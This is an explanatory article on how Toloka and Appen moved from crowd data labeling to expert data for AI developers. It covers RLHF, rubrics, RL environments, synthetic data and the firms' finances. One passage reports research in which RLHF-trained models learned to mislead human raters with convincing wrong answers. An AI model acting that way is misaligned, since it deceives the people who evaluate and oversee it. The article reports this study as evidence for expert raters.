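# Toloka and Appen: how the leaders of two older data-labeling firms turned to expert data for AI models

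## What did data-labeling firms sell, and what do AI developers buy now?

Data labeling, or annotation, means attaching answers, categories or ratings to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them or its developers can test it against them. For example, a labeler might tag a photograph "dog" or rate how well a web page answers a search. Toloka, run by Olga Megorskaya, began inside the Russian search company Yandex as an online platform where large numbers of people did this work in short paid tasks. Appen, a listed Australian company founded in 1996 and led by chief executive Ryan Kolln, did much the same for technology companies elsewhere.

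Each firm relied on a crowd, a large pool of freelancers who pick up tasks through a website. Appen's *2026 Annual General Meeting* (2026) puts its crowd at more than a million people. The two firms sold dependable answers as well as labor. Getting those answers from strangers was the harder part, and the methods for doing so largely explain why the trade grew so large and why it suits today's AI developers rather badly.

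### How a crowd produces a label

Suppose a client has 100,000 photographs and wants to know which show cats and which show dogs. The client splits the job into pages of a few photographs, writes instructions, sets a price per page and opens the pages to the crowd. More than one worker labels each photograph, and Toloka calls the number of answers per item the overlap.

Some workers click at random, and some are bots. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers*, a 2023 guide for clients, recommends making at least 1% of the questions control questions, to which the client already knows the answers. Workers who get too many wrong lose access to the job, and those who do well can earn more. If a page takes at least 15 seconds to do properly, the client can also suspend anyone who finishes three pages out of ten faster than that. Since no two written texts, recordings or photographs are alike, the client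 or other workers review them instead and send the bad ones back.

The usual way to combine several answers into one is a majority vote. Say three workers answer independently and each is right 80% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such workers, it is right 94.2% of the time. A client can therefore improve accuracy by paying for more cheap answers, without finding better workers.

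Toloka's *Aggregation Methods* points out that this simple model treats all workers as equally able and all questions as equally hard. Better methods drop those assumptions. If a worker is right with probability p, the best weight for that worker's vote on a question with two possible answers is ln(p/(1 − p)). A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4, so one vote from the more accurate worker outweighs five from workers who are right 60% of the time. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate workers' error rates from the pattern of agreement among their answers, without knowing the true answers.

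All of this depends on p being above one half. If workers get a graduate physics problem instead of photographs, and only one in five can solve it while the rest choose the same tempting wrong answer, the majority of three is wrong 89.6% of the time and the majority of five 94.2%, so paying for more answers makes the result worse. The more sophisticated weighting may not help either, because a method that learns from agreement tends to mark down the one person who disagreed and was right. Control questions could in principle identify that person, but the client would first need to hire a physicist to write and answer them.

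### Paying people for their preferences

A chatbot's plan for a week in Lisbon has no correct label. Developers instead ask people which of two answers they prefer, which is easier, and train the model towards the answers people choose. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used in the year it launched ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and Scale AI, a younger labeling firm.

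The contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a number r, its reward, so that the gap between two rewards predicts which answer a person would pick:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^-(rA - rB))

The formula gives 50% if the rewards are equal, about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The chatbot then writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. No human reads most of those answers, so a developer can use a limited set of comparisons to score any amount of new text. People preferred the output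 of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Comparing answers looks a lot like a crowd firm's older labeling work, since the tasks are fairly short and many people can do them. The difference is in how disagreement is interpreted. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A majority vote would treat the dissent as noise, but under the formula above it can indicate that the two answers are close in quality.

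RLHF has the same weakness as the vote. The reward model learns what raters approve of, which matches what is correct only if the raters can recognize a correct answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers to hard reading and programming questions. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no more accurate, and people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming ones. This result is probably the best argument for paying more for raters who know the subject.

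### Expert problems, rubrics and environments

Expert data consists of problems, solutions, corrections or ratings from people with professional or academic training. In the simplest case, a specialist writes a problem that current models get wrong, along with a worked solution, and a second specialist checks both. The developer can then train a model on the solution or reserve the problem for testing.

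Many professional questions have no single right answer, so experts write a rubric for each one, a list of things that a good answer must contain or avoid. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), for example, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. Each criterion is worth a number of points, which can be negative. A language model reads a chatbot's reply and decides which criteria it meets. The physicians write the criteria only once, and marking costs very little after that. HealthBench is a test, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025), a paper from Scale AI, showed that a rubric score can also serve as the reward in training.

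Developers also buy RL environments to train AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer. An RL environment is a simulated task with a way of scoring success, in which the model learns by trial and error. For example, an agent might be given a working copy of a company's expenses software, filled with invented claims, and told to reject every claim that lacks a receipt. The agent clicks through the software, and at the end a script compares the database with what it ought to contain. The agent can fail thousands of times without affecting any real refunds. Foody (2026) heads Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. According to his *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor bought a startup whose team had spent two years rebuilding hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on.

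In the early days, one contribution took about half a minute, according to Toloka's *From human intelligence to Hybrid AI*, the announcement of its Tendem freelance service. A useful item for a frontier model can now take an expert hours, days or even weeks. Giving the same task to several people no longer makes sense at that length, since few clients will pay five mathematicians to spend a week on the same problem. The supplier instead has to find the right person beforehand and have a colleague review the result, which is more like running a consultancy or an academic journal than managing a crowd of workers.

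Appen still sells the older services alongside the newer ones. Its 2026 list includes recorded speech in more than 60 languages and labeled video for self-driving cars, as well as RL environments, doctorate-level mathematics and legal annotation.

### What AI can do instead

Data-labeling firms first lost the market for simple text labels. In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), the chatbot sorted tweets and news articles by attributes such as topic and stance. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than workers on Amazon's crowd platform, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. It's hard to see how a crowd firm could compete on this kind of work, and the models have improved a great deal since.

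AI can partly replace human preference judgments too. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues had a language model make the comparisons instead of people, then trained on them in the usual way. Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to the untuned starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for summaries from a model trained on human comparisons. This near-tie may not hold for harder subjects, where the AI judge may miss the same errors as the model it is judging. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues got better reward models by splitting the comparisons between people and a model than by using either alone. These results suggest that developers will want fewer human comparisons and will choose more carefully which ones to buy.

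Training may not need a human judge when a computer can check the answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics and programming problems, using automatic checks as the reward and no human-written solutions to imitate. The model's score on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers from the model, much as labeling firms had done with answers from several workers, raised the score to 86.7%. Somebody still had to supply the problems and the correct final answers. The method also works only on tasks that can be checked, which is one reason developers pay for environments and rubrics that make more kinds of work checkable.

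Synthetic data comes from an AI model instead of people. Firms that sell human data often warn of "model collapse", a loss of quality when models train on the output of other models, and Kolln repeated the warning to Appen's shareholders in May 2026. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) demonstrated the effect in a laboratory experiment that trained a small language model on text, then trained each new copy on the previous model's output. Rare words and facts disappeared first, and by the ninth generation a passage about medieval buildings had turned into a list of jackrabbits.

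That experiment discarded most or all of the human text at each step, which no sensible developer would do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the old data and added the new output to it. In a simple statistical model they solved exactly, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces the old, but stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times its starting level if the data accumulates, regardless of the number of generations. Their experiments with language models gave similar results.

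More recent work has complicated this without overturning it. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) proved for a class of simple models that even 1% of synthetic data, if it differs systematically from real data, can keep the error above a certain level no matter how much more data is added. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) tested more than a thousand language models trained on different mixtures of data. At large data sizes, training on one-third web text rephrased by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same quality five to ten times faster than training on ordinary web text alone, and showed no sign of collapse. Textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch did worse, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts.

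So both the kind of synthetic data and the other data used with it matter. The studies support keeping human text in the training set and checking the model-written text added to it. They give much less support to the idea that developers must keep buying as much new human data as before. In practice, some data is partly human and partly synthetic. In one 2026 Appen project, experts corrected documents that a model had written for RL environments.

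### The newer rivals

Much of the money for this work goes to companies younger than Toloka and Appen. Surge AI took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI $870 million, according to Vinn and Hu (2025), in *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*. Scale then had its best year in 2025, even though its founder left for Meta, and reached a rate of a billion dollars a year, according to Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*. Mercor, founded in 2023, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than two and a half times Appen's $230.8 million for all of 2025. About 91% of Mercor's revenue came from companies that build AI models. Both Mercor figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and that 茄子 (2026) summarized in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. By June, Mercor's revenue was running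 at more than $2 billion a year, according to its chief executive, quoted by Riley (2026) in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. These figures call for some caution because contractors reportedly receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, as Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* notes, and because AI developers cut their spending on labeling from time to time, as Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information has pointed out.

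## How did Olga Megorskaya turn Toloka from a Yandex crowd platform into an expert-data company?

Olga Megorskaya worked on crowdsourcing at Yandex before the company launched Toloka in 2014, and she later became Toloka's chief executive. Yandex had plenty of work for the platform because a search engine needs a steady supply of people to judge its results. Nebius (2024), the Dutch group that Toloka later became part of, calls Megorskaya its founder and says she has more than a decade of experience in AI and data labeling. However, Toloka started inside Yandex and remained part of the Yandex group for its first ten years.

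Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended that arrangement. Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex's shares, the EU imposed sanctions on its co-founder, Arkady Volozh, and the Kremlin managed the company's breakup, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Billionaire Volozh's Wealth Jumps After Breakup With Russia* (2025). In July 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company finished selling its Russian businesses, including Toloka's Russian operations, to Russian buyers. The remaining business became Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out computing power for AI. Nebius kept the rest of Toloka, which had about 200 staff and its senior managers in Amsterdam.

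Toloka was a side business for Nebius from the start. In the overview it published that month, Nebius said it might bring outside investors into its smaller companies, and ten months later it did so with Toloka.

### Replacing the crowd with experts

Nebius's July 2024 overview dates Toloka's change of business model to 2023, but Nebius (2025), reporting the results for 2024, described the change as Toloka's main task of 2024. The work probably began in 2023 and took until the end of 2024. In July 2024 the old crowd platform was still running and was due to close by the end of the year. The overview also describes generative AI as Toloka's main source of income in one paragraph but forecasts in another that it would become so.

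Toloka began to hire specialists as contractors instead of drawing on a mass audience, and gave them a language model to assist them. In April 2024 it opened Mindrift, a separate site for recruiting and managing these experts. It also wrote a new platform from scratch, because the old one was for labeling existing data and the experts had to create new data. Toloka finished moving to the new platform in December.

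By July 2024 Toloka had more than 5,000 experts and could add about 1,500 a month. Nebius expected a gross margin of 45–50% on the generative AI work, so roughly half of each dollar from clients would be left after direct costs, such as paying the experts.

At the end of 2024, Toloka's newer services included data from programmers and mathematicians, evaluation of models that reason through problems, and red teaming of AI agents, in which people try to get an agent to behave harmfully. Experts also tested agents in virtual environments, as Volozh wrote to shareholders in Nebius' *Form 20-F* (2025).

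Toloka's revenue grew by 140% in 2024, but from a small base. Nebius announced the growth rate without the revenue itself, though its other figures limit how large that revenue could have been. The whole group took in $37.9 million in the last quarter of 2024, and more than half came from the cloud business. That left less than $19 million for Toloka, the self-driving company Avride and the training company TripleTen combined. Even if Toloka had earned all of it, that would amount to about $76 million a year, less than a tenth of Surge AI's revenue.

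### The 2025 investment

In May 2025 Toloka announced an investment led by Bezos Expeditions, Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Mikhail Parakhin, Shopify's chief technology officer, also invested. The total was $72 million, according to Toloka's *Tendem introduces a new standard for getting work done better and faster* (2025).

Nebius (2025) said it would give up its majority of the votes in Toloka but keep a "significant majority economic stake". Parakhin would become executive chairman of a new board. Megorskaya would stay on as chief executive and join the board, along with Volozh and Charles Ryan, an independent director of Nebius.

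A company can separate votes, which decide who sits on the board, from an economic stake, which is a claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale. One way is to issue some shares with more votes than others, although Nebius did not explain how it had separated them here. Nebius therefore only partly spun Toloka out. It can no longer outvote everyone else, but it still stands to gain the most if Toloka does well, and two of the four directors it named came from Nebius.

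The announcement listed six clients: Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Shopify, the coding-model developer Poolside and the image-generation company Recraft. Three of them have ties to the new investors. Bezos founded Amazon, and Parakhin works for Shopify and advises Recraft, according to Megorskaya in *Toloka fuels next stage of growth with investment led by Bezos Expeditions*. Volozh's letter the week before also listed the software company ServiceNow and two businesses in Toloka's own group, Avride and Nebius. None of this is improper, and the investors may well have come to know Toloka by using it. But the lists are weaker evidence of demand from companies without such ties than they appear, and they don't show how much each client spends.

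### What Nebius' accounts still show

A company that controls a subsidiary, usually by holding most of the votes, normally adds all of the subsidiary's revenue and costs to its own, which is called consolidation. Once Nebius lost its majority of votes, it switched to the equity method, under which an investor reports only its share of the other company's profit or loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Toloka had revenue of $100 million and costs of $110 million, and that Nebius was entitled to 70% of its profit or loss. If Nebius consolidated Toloka, it would include both totals in its accounts. Under the equity method, it would report only a $7 million loss, which would not be enough to work out Toloka's sales. Because Toloka is private, outsiders lost their best regular view of its business when Nebius stopped consolidating it.

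The change did briefly give a better view of Toloka's finances, because Nebius had to report Toloka's past results separately as "discontinued operations". These had a net loss of $9.2 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to comparison figures that Nebius (2026) published a year later. The discontinued business used $13.4 million of cash in its operations that quarter and had $7.3 million left at the end. Toloka evidently needed money, from Nebius or someone else. At that rate of cash use, $72 million would last about 16 months, though the rate may have changed a lot since.

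Nebius now groups Toloka with other equity-method holdings on one line of its accounts. That line showed a profit of $0.1 million in the first quarter of 2025. Nebius (2025) reported a loss of $6.3 million for the second quarter, when Toloka was added, and the loss for the first quarter of 2026 was $7.6 million. The timing suggests that Toloka was still losing money, although other holdings may account for some of the loss.

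The stake's value is harder to determine. Nebius valued all its equity-method holdings together at $32.3 million in June 2025, $11.1 million at the end of that year and $6.4 million in March 2026. These figures fall each quarter by Nebius' share of any losses, so they are not market prices. They may also leave out part of the Toloka stake. In the quarter of the deal, Nebius recorded $81.9 million of income from discontinued operations, most of it probably a paper gain from revaluing the Toloka shares it kept. Toloka's net assets were only about $14 million at the end of 2024, so a gain of that size suggests a valuation well above $32.3 million. If so, Nebius may carry the rest among its other investments.

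The balance sheets in Nebius' quarterly results don't list Toloka separately. Nebius refers investors to the annual report it filed on April 30, 2026 for details of discontinued operations. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Nebius (2026) still named Toloka among the companies it owns a stake in.

### How Tendem works

In November 2025 Toloka launched Tendem, a service that sells finished work to consultants, marketers and small businesses. It gives Toloka a second market for the work of the experts who produce its training data. Toloka had long been able to automate short tasks, but a long job first needs a plan. A human project manager used to write that plan, and in Tendem a language model writes it.

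Suppose a consultant wants contact details for 50 dental suppliers in Spain and a two-page summary of the market. The consultant describes the job in plain language and attaches any files. The AI agent asks about anything unclear, such as whether wholesalers count. It then breaks the job into steps and marks the risky ones for an expert to supervise. Software picks an expert with suitable skills and estimates how long the job will take.

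The agent does most of the searching and spreadsheet work. If two sources disagree on an address or an automatic check fails, the expert corrects the work or takes it over. Lighter checks run throughout, for example to confirm that totals add up and that citations match their sources. When the work is complete, the system compares it with the original request, then delivers it or sends it back.

Toloka's descriptions differ on who makes that last comparison. The blog post announcing the service promises human verification of every deliverable. The press release says that people verify the work "where needed", and in the technical paper's step-by-step account, software checks everything and passes uncertain cases to a human reviewer. The difference matters because the product's selling point is that people check the result, and software can miss an error without flagging the case as uncertain.

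AI agents can also use Tendem directly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. An agent that gets stuck can send a question to an expert and receive an answer in a form it can process.

Nebius advertises this version with a network of more than 10,000 vetted experts in over 20 fields, whereas Megorskaya wrote in May 2025 of more than 200,000 "experts and annotators" in over 50. The figures probably count different people. If Toloka had kept adding 1,500 experts a month to the 5,000 it had in July 2024, it would have had about 20,000 by May 2025 and 29,000 by that November, when it wrote of "tens of thousands" in a press release. That would make most of the 200,000 annotators who do simpler work. The 10,000 may be the people who have passed the checks for Tendem, but Toloka and Nebius haven't published a breakdown.

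### The benchmark behind Tendem's claims

Nebius also promises AI developers that Tendem will improve task completeness by 22.3 percentage points and resolve tasks 53% faster, but doesn't say compared with what. Both numbers are improvements over freelancers on the Upwork marketplace. They come from *Tendem* (2025), in which Chernyshev, Artemova, Zhukov and colleagues at Toloka also compared the service with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent.

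The team had practitioners write 94 tasks of the kinds common on freelance sites, including market research, data cleaning and finding business contacts. Each task went to all three competitors. Reviewers then graded the results as good, mediocre or bad without seeing which system had produced them.

| | Tendem | Upwork freelancers | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good overall | 74.5% | 53.2% | 40.4% |
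| Bad overall | 8.5% | 21.3% | 36.2% |
| Good for completeness | 81.9% | 59.6% | 48.9% |
| Good for accuracy | 74.5% | 63.8% | 48.9% |
| Median total time | 16.4 hours | 35.0 hours | about 8 minutes |
| Median price | $32.00 | $50.00 | subscription |
| Average price | $69.20 | $48.00 | subscription |

The gap in completeness is 21 tasks out of 94. Chance is unlikely to explain Tendem's lead in overall quality, since a difference that large would have a probability of 0.0012 if the two were equally good, according to the paper's statistical test. The choice of freelancers is a bigger concern, because Toloka generally took the cheapest bidder with a job-success rate above 80%, or a promising newcomer. Tendem cost 44% more than these freelancers on average, and it is quite possible that freelancers at $69 a task would have closed some of the gap.

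The paper emphasizes the median price, which is lower for Tendem. But a client who sends in many jobs pays the average, and all 94 tasks would have cost about $6,500 with Tendem and $4,500 on Upwork. Tendem's figure also covers labor and AI use, with no stated allowance for Toloka's profit, so customers might pay more.

The grading had weaknesses too. Only one reviewer graded each task, although others spot-checked many of the grades. The reviewers came from Toloka's professional network. Toloka gave the "human-only" freelancers no instructions about using AI, so they were free to use it.

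Nebius' advertisement overstates the results the most. It links the two numbers to "minimizing liability in high-stakes environments", but the test left out medical and legal advice and senior-level programming, and the paper lists high-stakes decisions as out of scope for Tendem. A developer whose agent is stuck would also want the comparison with the agent alone, where Tendem's gain in completeness was larger, at 33 points, but it took more than 100 times as long.

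### Megorskaya's case for keeping people involved

At the launch, Megorskaya said that AI provides scale and efficiency while people ensure accuracy, context and trust. In her May 2025 post, she had gone further, calling human input essential to AI development and promising a future that "will always have a place for humans in it". She has a commercial interest in this view, since Toloka sells human input. Parakhin, who said at the launch that pure AI "isn't the finish line", is an investor in the company.

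The view could still be right. It fits the finding that raters without enough time or knowledge approve convincing wrong answers, and the 94 tasks suggest that a system that includes experts could beat a 2025 AI agent on ordinary office work. "Always" is much harder to defend, because AI judges and automatic checks have already taken over some verification, and Tendem uses a language model for planning that, by Toloka's account, once required a human manager. In July 2024, Nebius hoped to raise Toloka's margins further with automation, synthetic data and automatic labeling, which would mean paying for less human work per dollar of sales.

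The benchmark doesn't measure how much the experts contributed either, because Toloka didn't run Tendem's AI agent on the 94 office tasks without them. Toloka tested the agent alone only on public benchmarks, where it scored 71.0% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, and 39.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. ChatGPT Agent scored 68.9% and 41.6%, respectively. Tendem's lead over ChatGPT Agent on the office tasks could therefore come from the experts, from better planning and checking software, or from both. Toloka has published the tasks and every system's output, so other researchers can test how many of the tasks a current model completes without human help.

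## How has Ryan Kolln rebuilt Appen since Google left?

Appen was in trouble well before Google left. Five technology companies, including Google, supplied about 80% of its revenue, and by 2023 clients were rethinking their AI plans. Armughan Ahmad, the new chief executive, tried to move the company into generative AI that year. In the first half of 2023, revenue fell 24% to $138.9 million and the net loss grew from $9.4 million to $43.3 million, according to Capital Brief's *Appen widens first-half loss amid tech slowdown*.

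Former employees also described weak quality control. This is a bigger problem for expert data, where a client can't rely on other workers to outvote a careless one.

In January 2024, Google gave Appen notice that it was ending their contract. Google had provided $82.8 million of Appen's $273 million revenue in 2023, or 30%. After paying its crowd workers, Appen kept only 26 cents of each dollar from Google, compared with about 39 cents across the whole company in 2024. Appen still lost about $21.5 million a year that had gone towards salaries, software and offices, a large sum for a company already making losses. Kolln, who had worked at Appen since 2018, became chief executive in February 2024.

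### Lower costs and a narrower choice of customers

Kolln changed the executive team and cut costs, and results improved fairly quickly. Appen's preferred measure of profit is underlying EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, excluding restructuring and certain other one-off costs. It rose to $1 million in the third quarter of 2024, from a loss of $7.5 million a year earlier, according to Capital Brief's *Appen shares rise on Q3 earnings bump*.

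Appen also raised money from investors that October. Its cash fell from $62.4 million after the fundraising to $54.8 million at the end of the year, as Capital Brief's *Appen revenue jumps on AI growth* reported, partly because Appen had to pay more contractors for new projects before its clients paid.

Kolln continued to cut costs in 2025, reducing annual costs outside China by $10 million, even after paying for new hires. He saved roughly another $4 million by scaling back work for the US government. About 100 people left Appen that year, according to Appen's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), although total staff rose slightly to 1,185, probably because the Chinese business was expanding. In August 2026 Kolln announced a further $12 million of savings outside China, about 70% of it due by the end of the year.

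Some of these savings come from AI, the same kind of automation that took away some of Appen's older business. The company uses AI to interview applicants, check their work and give them feedback, and has automated parts of project delivery.

Kolln has focused sales on companies that already buy large amounts of training data, mainly the biggest cloud companies and the builders of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. These companies are easier to sell to than, say, an insurer that first has to decide whether it needs training data. But there aren't many of them, and Appen already depended on too few clients.

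These buyers also expect a supplier to understand their research. Appen hired more than 20 people with AI backgrounds in 2025, mostly to run projects and win new ones, and it assigns dedicated teams to its most important clients. But it has been spending less on its own technology. Product development cost $19.0 million in 2025, or 8.2% of revenue, and $7.5 million in the first half of 2026, or 6.3%.

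### The projects of 2026

Kolln described five new projects to shareholders in May 2026. In the robotics project, labelers marked each action in videos filmed from the viewpoint of a person doing a task by hand, so that a robot's model could learn from them. They also scored robots that people were operating remotely on measures such as how accurately the robot gripped an object. Together the two jobs produced more than 50,000 items.

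In the coding project, Appen's workers looked for errors and security weaknesses in code that a client's model had written. The client signed in the first quarter and had expanded the work several times by May.

For Appen's work on RL environments, its experts found and fixed mistakes in a set of 1,000 model-written documents across 20 fields. An agent learning to process invoices, for example, needs a folder of invoices to practise on. A language model can write these cheaply, but it may repeat an invoice or invent a supplier that appears nowhere else in the files. The agent could then lose points for a correct answer.

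The other two projects are closer to what Appen has always done. People in several countries compared the output of music-generating models, and Appen supplied data in about 60 languages for a speech model. Appen says two of the five projects were its first for the model builders involved, so the new salespeople and specialists may be having some effect. Kolln did not name the clients or give revenue for any project.

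The annual report has more detail on an earlier project for Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses. Appen's contributors ranked the model's answers, scored its conversations and rewrote weak replies. The work took more than 2,400 expert hours over 12 weeks, or about 200 hours a week, which is equivalent to about five people working full time. Nearmap, an aerial-photography company, has committed to at least 180,000 hours of image and 3D labeling a year. That is about 17 times as many hours as the Cohere project would take if it ran all year at the same pace, and although expert hours cost more, they probably don't cost 17 times as much.

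### Growth in China and decline elsewhere

Appen divides its results between Appen China, which also covers Japan and Korea, and Appen Global, which covers everything else. The figures below are in millions of US dollars, and underlying EBITDA leaves out currency gains and losses.

| | FY24 | FY25 | H1 2025 | H1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appen China revenue | 58.9 | 102.9 | 42.2 | 76.2 |
| Appen Global revenue | 175.4 | 127.9 | 59.8 | 43.7 |
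| Total revenue | 234.3 | 230.8 | 102.1 | 119.9 |
| Appen China's share | 25% | 45% | 41% | 64% |
| Appen China underlying EBITDA | 1.4 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.1 |
| Appen Global underlying EBITDA | 9.2 | 5.8 | -3.6 | -4.5 |

The 2024 total includes about $13 million from Google's last months as a customer. Excluding Google, Appen's revenue rose by about 16% in 2024 and 4.5% in 2025. Appen Global's revenue fell by 21% in 2025, also excluding Google, and by another 27% in the first half of 2026. Almost all of the revenue recovery has therefore come from China.

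Appen China grew by selling more to its existing large technology clients and by adding new ones. Some of these clients are expanding abroad and need data in other languages. The division has moved away from labeling for self-driving cars towards generative AI. It also sells ready-made datasets, which are very profitable because Appen can sell the same recordings or images many times. By June 2026 the division's sales were running at more than $175 million a year, according to Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026). Appen estimates from public information that it is the largest AI data company in China, with more than twice the revenue of its nearest competitor.

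Generative AI explains only part of the growth that Kolln attributes to it. Excluding Google, it brought in 29.0% of Appen's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 24.6% a year earlier, according to the interim report Appen (2026) published in August. Revenue from generative AI rose from about $25 million to $35 million, which accounts for slightly more than half of the company's growth. Even if Appen China had earned all $35 million, more than half of its revenue would still have come from other work. Generative AI's share of revenue also hasn't risen steadily, since it was 44.1% in the last quarter of 2025.

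One large project explains part of that peak. Appen Global's revenue rose 56% to $41.4 million in the last quarter of 2025, helped by a generative AI contract that grew faster than planned and that Appen had expected to be worth at least $10 million. The shares rose 32% in response, according to The Motley Fool's *Why are Appen shares rocketing 32% on Thursday?* (2026). Three months later, Appen (2026) reported that the division's revenue had fallen to $19.9 million, and the shares fell 28% in a day, according to The Motley Fool's *Why Appen shares just crashed 28% despite a return to growth* (2026). Appen says the division usually earns more in the second half of the year, but the season can't explain this drop, since revenue was also 37% lower than in the first quarter of 2025.

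Revenue at the Appen Global division recovered to $23.8 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Appen, 2026). Kolln emphasized that revenue from clients other than its largest had risen 65% since the first quarter. The division as a whole grew by only 20%, so if those other clients supplied more than about 30% of its revenue in the first quarter, the largest client must have cut its spending in the second.

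### The third quarter and the forecast

Appen released its third-quarter report on October 29, 2026. Revenue was $73.9 million, up 34% on a year earlier, and underlying EBITDA rose from $1.0 million to $10.3 million, according to an AI-written summary in Quartr's *Appen (APX) investor relations material*. The summary attributes the growth to both divisions but gives no figures for either.

If Appen China had kept up its June pace, it would have earned about $44 million in the quarter, leaving about $30 million for Appen Global. That compares with about $27 million for Appen Global in the third quarter of 2025, so Appen Global probably grew, unless Appen China's sales had risen to a pace of about $189 million a year or more.

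Appen still forecasts 2026 revenue of $270–300 million and an underlying EBITDA margin of about 5–10%, but now expects to finish in the lower half of the revenue range. That would require $76–91 million in the last quarter, compared with about $73 million in the same quarter of 2025. This looks achievable, although Appen missed its previous forecast. It had predicted $235–260 million for 2025 and warned that July that it was heading for the low end, according to Capital Brief's *Appen shares sink after full-year revenue warning*. Actual revenue was $230.8 million.

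### Underlying profit and net losses

Appen's underlying EBITDA more than tripled in 2025, from $3.5 million to $12.2 million before currency effects. But its statutory net loss, which includes every cost that accounting rules require, grew from $20.0 million in 2024 to $21.8 million in 2025.

Most of the gap is $31.3 million of depreciation and amortization, which spread the cost of equipment, software and acquired businesses over several years. Before those are subtracted, $3.0 million of restructuring costs, partly offset by a small currency gain, reduce the $12.2 million to about $9.5 million.

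It's reasonable to ignore some of this, because about $5 million came from writing down acquired software faster than planned, which Appen won't have to repeat. But Appen also records much of the cost of building its own platforms as an asset ($11.5 million in 2025). Appen pays for this work every year, but the spending never reduces EBITDA because it only shows up later as amortization, which EBITDA excludes.

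Appen's net loss fell to $4.5 million in the first half of 2026, from $19.3 million a year earlier. Half of the improvement came from lower depreciation and amortization, and most of the rest came from better trading.

Appen's cash, however, fell by $15.1 million in those six months, to $44.7 million. Some of the drop was due to timing, because the value of work that Appen had done but not yet billed rose by almost $13 million. Such delays even out over a longer period. In the 18 months to June 2026, Appen's operations brought in $18.8 million, but it spent $25.9 million on software and equipment and $7.5 million on leases. It has no debt and isn't about to run out of money, but by mid-2026 its operations weren't yet bringing in enough cash to cover this spending.

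Appen's payments to freelancers rose by only 6% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while pay for employees working directly on projects rose by 66%. Appen seems to be meeting much of the new demand with its own staff instead of the million freelancers it advertises.

### Selling to American and Chinese developers

In August 2026 Kolln described Appen as one of the few data suppliers working across "both frontiers of AI", meaning Western and Chinese model builders. Because it serves both, Appen can grow whichever side gains ground. A Chinese company launching a product in Brazil or Indonesia also needs the kind of international workforce that Appen spent decades assembling.

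Operating both inside and outside China gives Appen limited protection, because Appen China earns all the profit. Without it, the company would have made an underlying loss of about $6.8 million in the first half of 2026. Appen could lose that business if Beijing restricted the use of foreign-owned data suppliers or Washington restricted work for Chinese AI companies. American clients might also hesitate to share their plans with a company that works for their Chinese competitors, because the data a lab orders can reveal what it is trying to teach its next model.

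Appen's annual report discusses politics mainly as part of a broader strategic risk, under the heading of "geoeconomic confrontations". Appen says it plans for different political and economic scenarios and looks for new markets to avoid relying too heavily on one segment. It rates this strategic risk as unchanged from the year before, even though China's share of revenue rose from 25% to 45% during 2025.

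Appen says the risk from its customers has increased. A few large technology companies supply much of its revenue and can change their spending quickly, as Google did. The five largest clients accounted for 67.9% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 71.4% a year earlier and about 80% before Kolln took over. Even so, losing an average client from the top five would cut Appen's revenue by about 14%.

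### Kolln's case for human data

Kolln argues that data now influences a model's performance more than algorithms or computing power do. He told shareholders in May 2026 that developers have largely used up the public internet, and that it gives none of them an advantage because they have all trained on it. He thinks models trained on synthetic data can struggle with unfamiliar situations. He called human data "the only data type that can push a model into new capabilities" and said the need for it was not temporary.

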